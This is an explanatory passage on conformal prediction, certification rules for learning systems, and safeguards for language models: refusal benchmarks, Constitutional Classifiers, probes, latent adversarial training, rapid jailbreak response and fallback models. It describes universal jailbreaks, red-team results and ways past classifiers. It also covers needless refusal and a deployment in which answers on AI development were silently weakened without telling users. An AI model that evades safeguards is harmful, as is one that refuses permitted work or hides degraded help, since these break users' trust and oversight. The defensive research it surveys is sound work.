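A system can also respond to errors by becoming more cautious. Conformal prediction gives each scan a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The hospital could accept the result when the set contains one label and otherwise send the scan to a radiologist. The standard method scores how poorly each label fits a scan, then uses labelled scans to choose a cut-off so that, for example, 90% of sets contain the correct label. This works if new scans resemble the labelled ones, but can fail after a shift.

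Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the cut-off after every prediction:

new level = old level + γ × (target error − miss)

Each prediction scores 1 if its set left out the correct label (a miss) and 0 if it included it (a success). Lowering the level makes the sets larger. With a target error of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. One miss and nine successes therefore cancel out, and one miss in ten is the target rate.

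The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After T predictions with a miss rate of m:

final level = starting level + γ × T × (target error − m)

Rearranging gives:

m − target error = (starting level − final level) / (γ × T)

The level cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the set includes every label, so there can be no miss and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so every prediction is a miss and the level falls. No single change is larger than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Starting at 0.1, it can therefore move by at most 0.91, which gives:

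difference between miss rate and target ≤ 0.91 / (0.01 × T) = 91/T

The miss rate is guaranteed to be within 9.1 percentage points of the 10% target after 1,000 scans, and within 0.91 points after 10,000. This holds for any data, even if an attacker chooses the scans.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, using a step size of 0.005. Its success rate over any two-year period stayed close to the 90% target. Without the adjustment, the success rate for some stocks moved far from the target, including during the 2008 financial crisis. A larger step size reacts to change faster but makes the sets vary more from one prediction to the next. Later versions tune the step size as they run.

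*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over time, so errors can come in long runs. In the example, 900 successes raise the level from 0.1 to 1. The next 112 sets could then all leave out the correct label before the level falls below 0. The overall miss rate would be 11%, well within the limit, but those 112 patients would have received no protection. The errors could also fall mainly on one group of patients.

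The method also needs the true label after each prediction, so if radiologists check only a sample of scans, the guarantee covers only that sample. PQ learning needs no labels for the test scans, but it requires a whole batch of them.

The guarantee does not hold for a new disease. The proof assumes that a set with every label must contain the correct one, but no set of known labels can include the correct label for an unknown infection. The level would keep falling while the misses continued. Adding "something else" as a possible label restores the guarantee, but the hospital may then have to send nearly every scan to a radiologist. It should therefore monitor the size of the sets as well as the miss rate.

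### EU and US rules on systems that change

Safety engineers have been cautious about systems that keep learning. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) brought together specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries to study how to certify machine learning. Their paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, covers only models that finish learning before the system enters service. Under European and American rules, developers can make later changes but are expected to plan for them.

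Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. If a system continues to learn after its release, the developer must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The spurious class of pacemaker scans described earlier is an example of such a feedback loop, because the network's false alarms become its training data. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning and manipulated inputs where appropriate. It sets no numerical limits, so the developer must still choose the conditions in the release test.

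Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the developer defined them in advance and included them in the documentation for the first assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance recommends that a manufacturer's plan have three parts:

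- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The release test would fit well in the protocol, with its conditions fixed before anyone sees the results. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may need a new submission.

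Planned changes should also keep the device within its intended use. A plan could therefore include retraining the lung-scan classifier for a new scanner. Adding a newly discovered infection would probably need a separate submission, because it changes what the device diagnoses and nobody could have described the disease in advance.

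## Applying the same steps to language-model safeguards

The hospital's steps also apply to a language model, a program that writes replies to written requests. Suppose its developer wants it to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon, even when the wording is unlike anything in its training. It should still answer a pupil's chemistry question. Most of the earlier terms have a counterpart:

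| Image classifier | Language model with safeguards |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Written rules on forbidden help, and the ways an attacker may phrase a request for it |
| Clean accuracy | Share of harmless requests the system answers |
| Robust accuracy | Share of dangerous requests the system blocks when an attacker chooses the wording |
| Novel input | A request whose subject or wording is unlike the training examples |
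| Abstaining | Refusing, or passing the request to a weaker model |

Missed dangerous requests correspond to lost robustness, and needless refusals correspond to lost clean accuracy. The developer has to measure both, because a system that refuses everything would miss no dangerous requests but would be useless. The comparison is weakest on attack limits, because an image attack can change each pixel by at most ε, while wording has no obvious equivalent. The evidence for language-model safeguards therefore comes from attempted attacks instead of proofs.

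### Measuring needless refusal

The usual test is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, along with 200 unsafe requests for contrast. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues used language models in 2024 to produce about 80,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. They found that models that refused a larger share of dangerous requests generally refused a larger share of harmless ones too.

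Both benchmarks consist of hard cases, so their refusal rates overstate how often models needlessly refuse ordinary users. If a model refuses 20% of such requests, but only one in 200 real requests resembles them, these needless refusals affect 0.1% of real requests. Developers therefore also measure refusals in real conversations.

Refusal training can make the problem worse. Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a few hundred safety examples made language models much safer, but that too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. A likely reason is that a model learns to react to alarming words if its training includes few harmless requests containing them.

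Anthropic reports that its recent Claude models rarely refuse harmless requests. In July 2026, it said Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. A month earlier, it described Claude Fable 5's rate as very low in the areas Anthropic's usage policy covers. These results cover only refusals by the models themselves. Separate filters around Fable 5 blocked many more harmless requests, so developers need to test the whole system.

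### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic designed to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on most dangerous questions in a subject. The filters target these jailbreaks because building a complex weapon takes many steps. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten.

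The training has four steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in plain language. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, while purifying restricted ones is forbidden.
2. Use a language model to write requests and answers covering every item on the list.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and have a language model devise further attacks.
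4. Add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers.

The answer classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. The third step serves the same purpose as adversarial training, although it covers only attacks that people or models can produce. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted list essential for limiting needless refusals.

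About 183 of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype safeguard took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten dangerous questions, for up to $15,000 per report. In an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable system would resist attack.

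For a more practical version, the researchers chose thresholds that blocked as many attacks as possible while keeping needless refusals within set limits, such as a rise of at most five percentage points on OR-Bench. In automated tests, attacks using jailbreak techniques left out of training succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. The classifiers also raised compute use by 23.7%.

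### A cheaper second generation

An answer may look harmless until someone reads it with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which judges the two together. This made the system harder to attack, but the safeguards needed 50% more compute.

A lightweight classifier screened all traffic and a better one checked only what the first flagged, which reduced the compute needed. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal. If the first uses a third as much compute as the second and flags 10% of traffic, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of using the second on everything.

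The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of values that the language model already computes while writing its answer. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Two changes to the training made the probe more reliable. The first averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word cannot trigger a refusal. If one token scores +10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25, which still counts as harmless. The second gives more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, training would label the harmless opening of a dangerous conversation as harmful, even though many safe conversations begin the same way.

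The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination worked better than two separate classifiers, probably because the probe's mistakes overlap less with a classifier's.

The table compares four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

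| System | Serious weaknesses found | Test attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier design's 0.38%, but their own version of that design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so the final system needlessly refused less than 0.05% of traffic.

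The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker. If it had the same rate of serious weaknesses as the first system, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as robust as the system in the third row, they would find one or none about 48% of the time. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody in the reward programme had found one for the third system either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

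### Latent adversarial training

These classifiers learn from examples of attacks. Latent adversarial training tries to prepare a model for attacks that nobody has written down, by changing its internal values instead of its input. It minimises:

E[max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(h(x) + d), y)]

Here h is the first part of the network, g is the rest, and d is a change to the values that pass between them. Many wordings may change those values in similar ways, so training against one internal change could protect against all of those wordings.

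Suppose one internal value measures how dangerous a request seems, and the model refuses if it exceeds 1. A plainly worded dangerous request gives 2, but an unfamiliar wording gives only 0.7, so the model answers. If latent adversarial training can shift the value by up to 1.5, it lowers the first request's value to 0.5 and trains the later layers to refuse anyway. The model would then probably refuse the unfamiliar wording too, but it may also refuse a harmless chemistry question that gives 0.6. As with pixel attacks, the limit on the shift can be too high.

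*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually improved both resistance to new kinds of attack and performance on ordinary data. It also helped remove trojans, hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model, without examples of the triggers. In a later version from Sheshadri and colleagues, the internal changes made during training push the model towards specific harmful behaviours. Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than those trained with a strong earlier method, and the training took far less computation. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish how well the method protects the much larger models now in use.

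### Rapid response to a new attack

If some attacks will succeed whatever the developer does, it matters how quickly the developer can respond. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), the defender starts with one example of a successful attack. A language model summarises the strategy and writes up to 1,000 similar attacks that make other dangerous requests. The defender then retrains a request filter on these attacks and on harmless requests, and resets its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

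Peng and colleagues tried this with six kinds of attack on three language models. After retraining on one example of each kind, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of modified versions that were not among the examples by a factor of more than 15. An attack that originally worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, or about 3% if modified.

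Training the filter on the full expanded set, rather than only on the observed examples, cut the attack success rate from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over original and modified attacks. Another defence, which searched requests for suspicious text patterns, also did well on the original attacks but much worse on modified ones. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests, though this result probably looks better than it should because the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection.

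The researchers also chose the modified attacks in advance. A real attacker could study the retrained filter and search for attacks it still misses, so the factor of 15 may not hold for long. And retraining comes too late if a single harmful answer can cause a disaster.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a deployed model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had trained the classifier against that technique, so the 99% figure is closer to Peng and colleagues' test on original attacks than to their test on modified ones. Users were not exposed to the old classifier during the repair, because Anthropic had suspended the model on 12 June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls.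 The model returned on 1 July.

Some jailbreaks don't need such an urgent response. In this case, less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic proposes rating each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain.

A developer also has to notice new attacks, and the grace period in continual adaptive robustness begins only then. In 2025, Anthropic said its methods for this included rewards for reporting jailbreaks and outside monitoring of public forums and black markets. A newer method prompts Claude to assess each conversation immediately after replying, which takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 this method flagged 78%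 of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would agree with the stronger classifier. That is too low for automatic blocking, but high enough to narrow down what reviewers need to check. Self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Before retraining on flagged conversations, a developer should also check them for poisoned feedback.

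### Falling back to a weaker model

Refusing is a poor way to abstain when a request is probably harmless. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests that the classifiers flagged. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers.

A needless fallback to a weaker model does less harm than a needless refusal, so the reasoning behind Chow's rule justifies a more cautious threshold. Suppose missing a dangerous request does 1,000 units of harm and a needless refusal does 1. The system should then refuse whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. If a needless fallback does only 0.2 units of harm, the threshold drops to about 0.02%. This assumes that the weaker model cannot give the dangerous help itself.

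Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, to leave what it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only harmless material. Outside testers who were offered rewards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, but some users were affected much more. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, so the overall average was a poor guide to what a biologist would experience.

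Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed their answer. Fable 5 originally gave less effective help with some requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. Anthropic apologised after criticism and said it would make these limits visible (Willison, 2026). When limits are hidden, users may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work, and they cannot report a false alarm they don't know about.

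Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later change that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests. Anthropic retrained the classifier to follow a new constitution that describes harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic says the classifier still generally blocks dangerous requests and research requests with both good and harmful uses, but it does not report how often the classifier misses such requests, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the change reduced robustness, or by how much.

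The next version brought a similar reduction in cybersecurity interventions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. Part of the reduction came from allowing the model to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. That part reflects a narrower threat model, so it is not evidence that the classifier became more accurate.

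In December 2026, the Fable models still pass many requests to other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity techniques, while Opus 5 answers those about biology and some kinds of language-model development. The system blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch to another model without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research.

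Anthropic instead offers some professionals a version with looser safeguards after checking who they are. Vetting helps because it makes dangerous requests rarer. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of dangerous virology questions and 5% of harmless ones. If one question in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier blocks about 56 harmless questions for each dangerous one. If vetting reduces the dangerous share to one in 100,000, the classifier blocks about 5,600 harmless questions for each dangerous one, and a looser threshold makes more sense.
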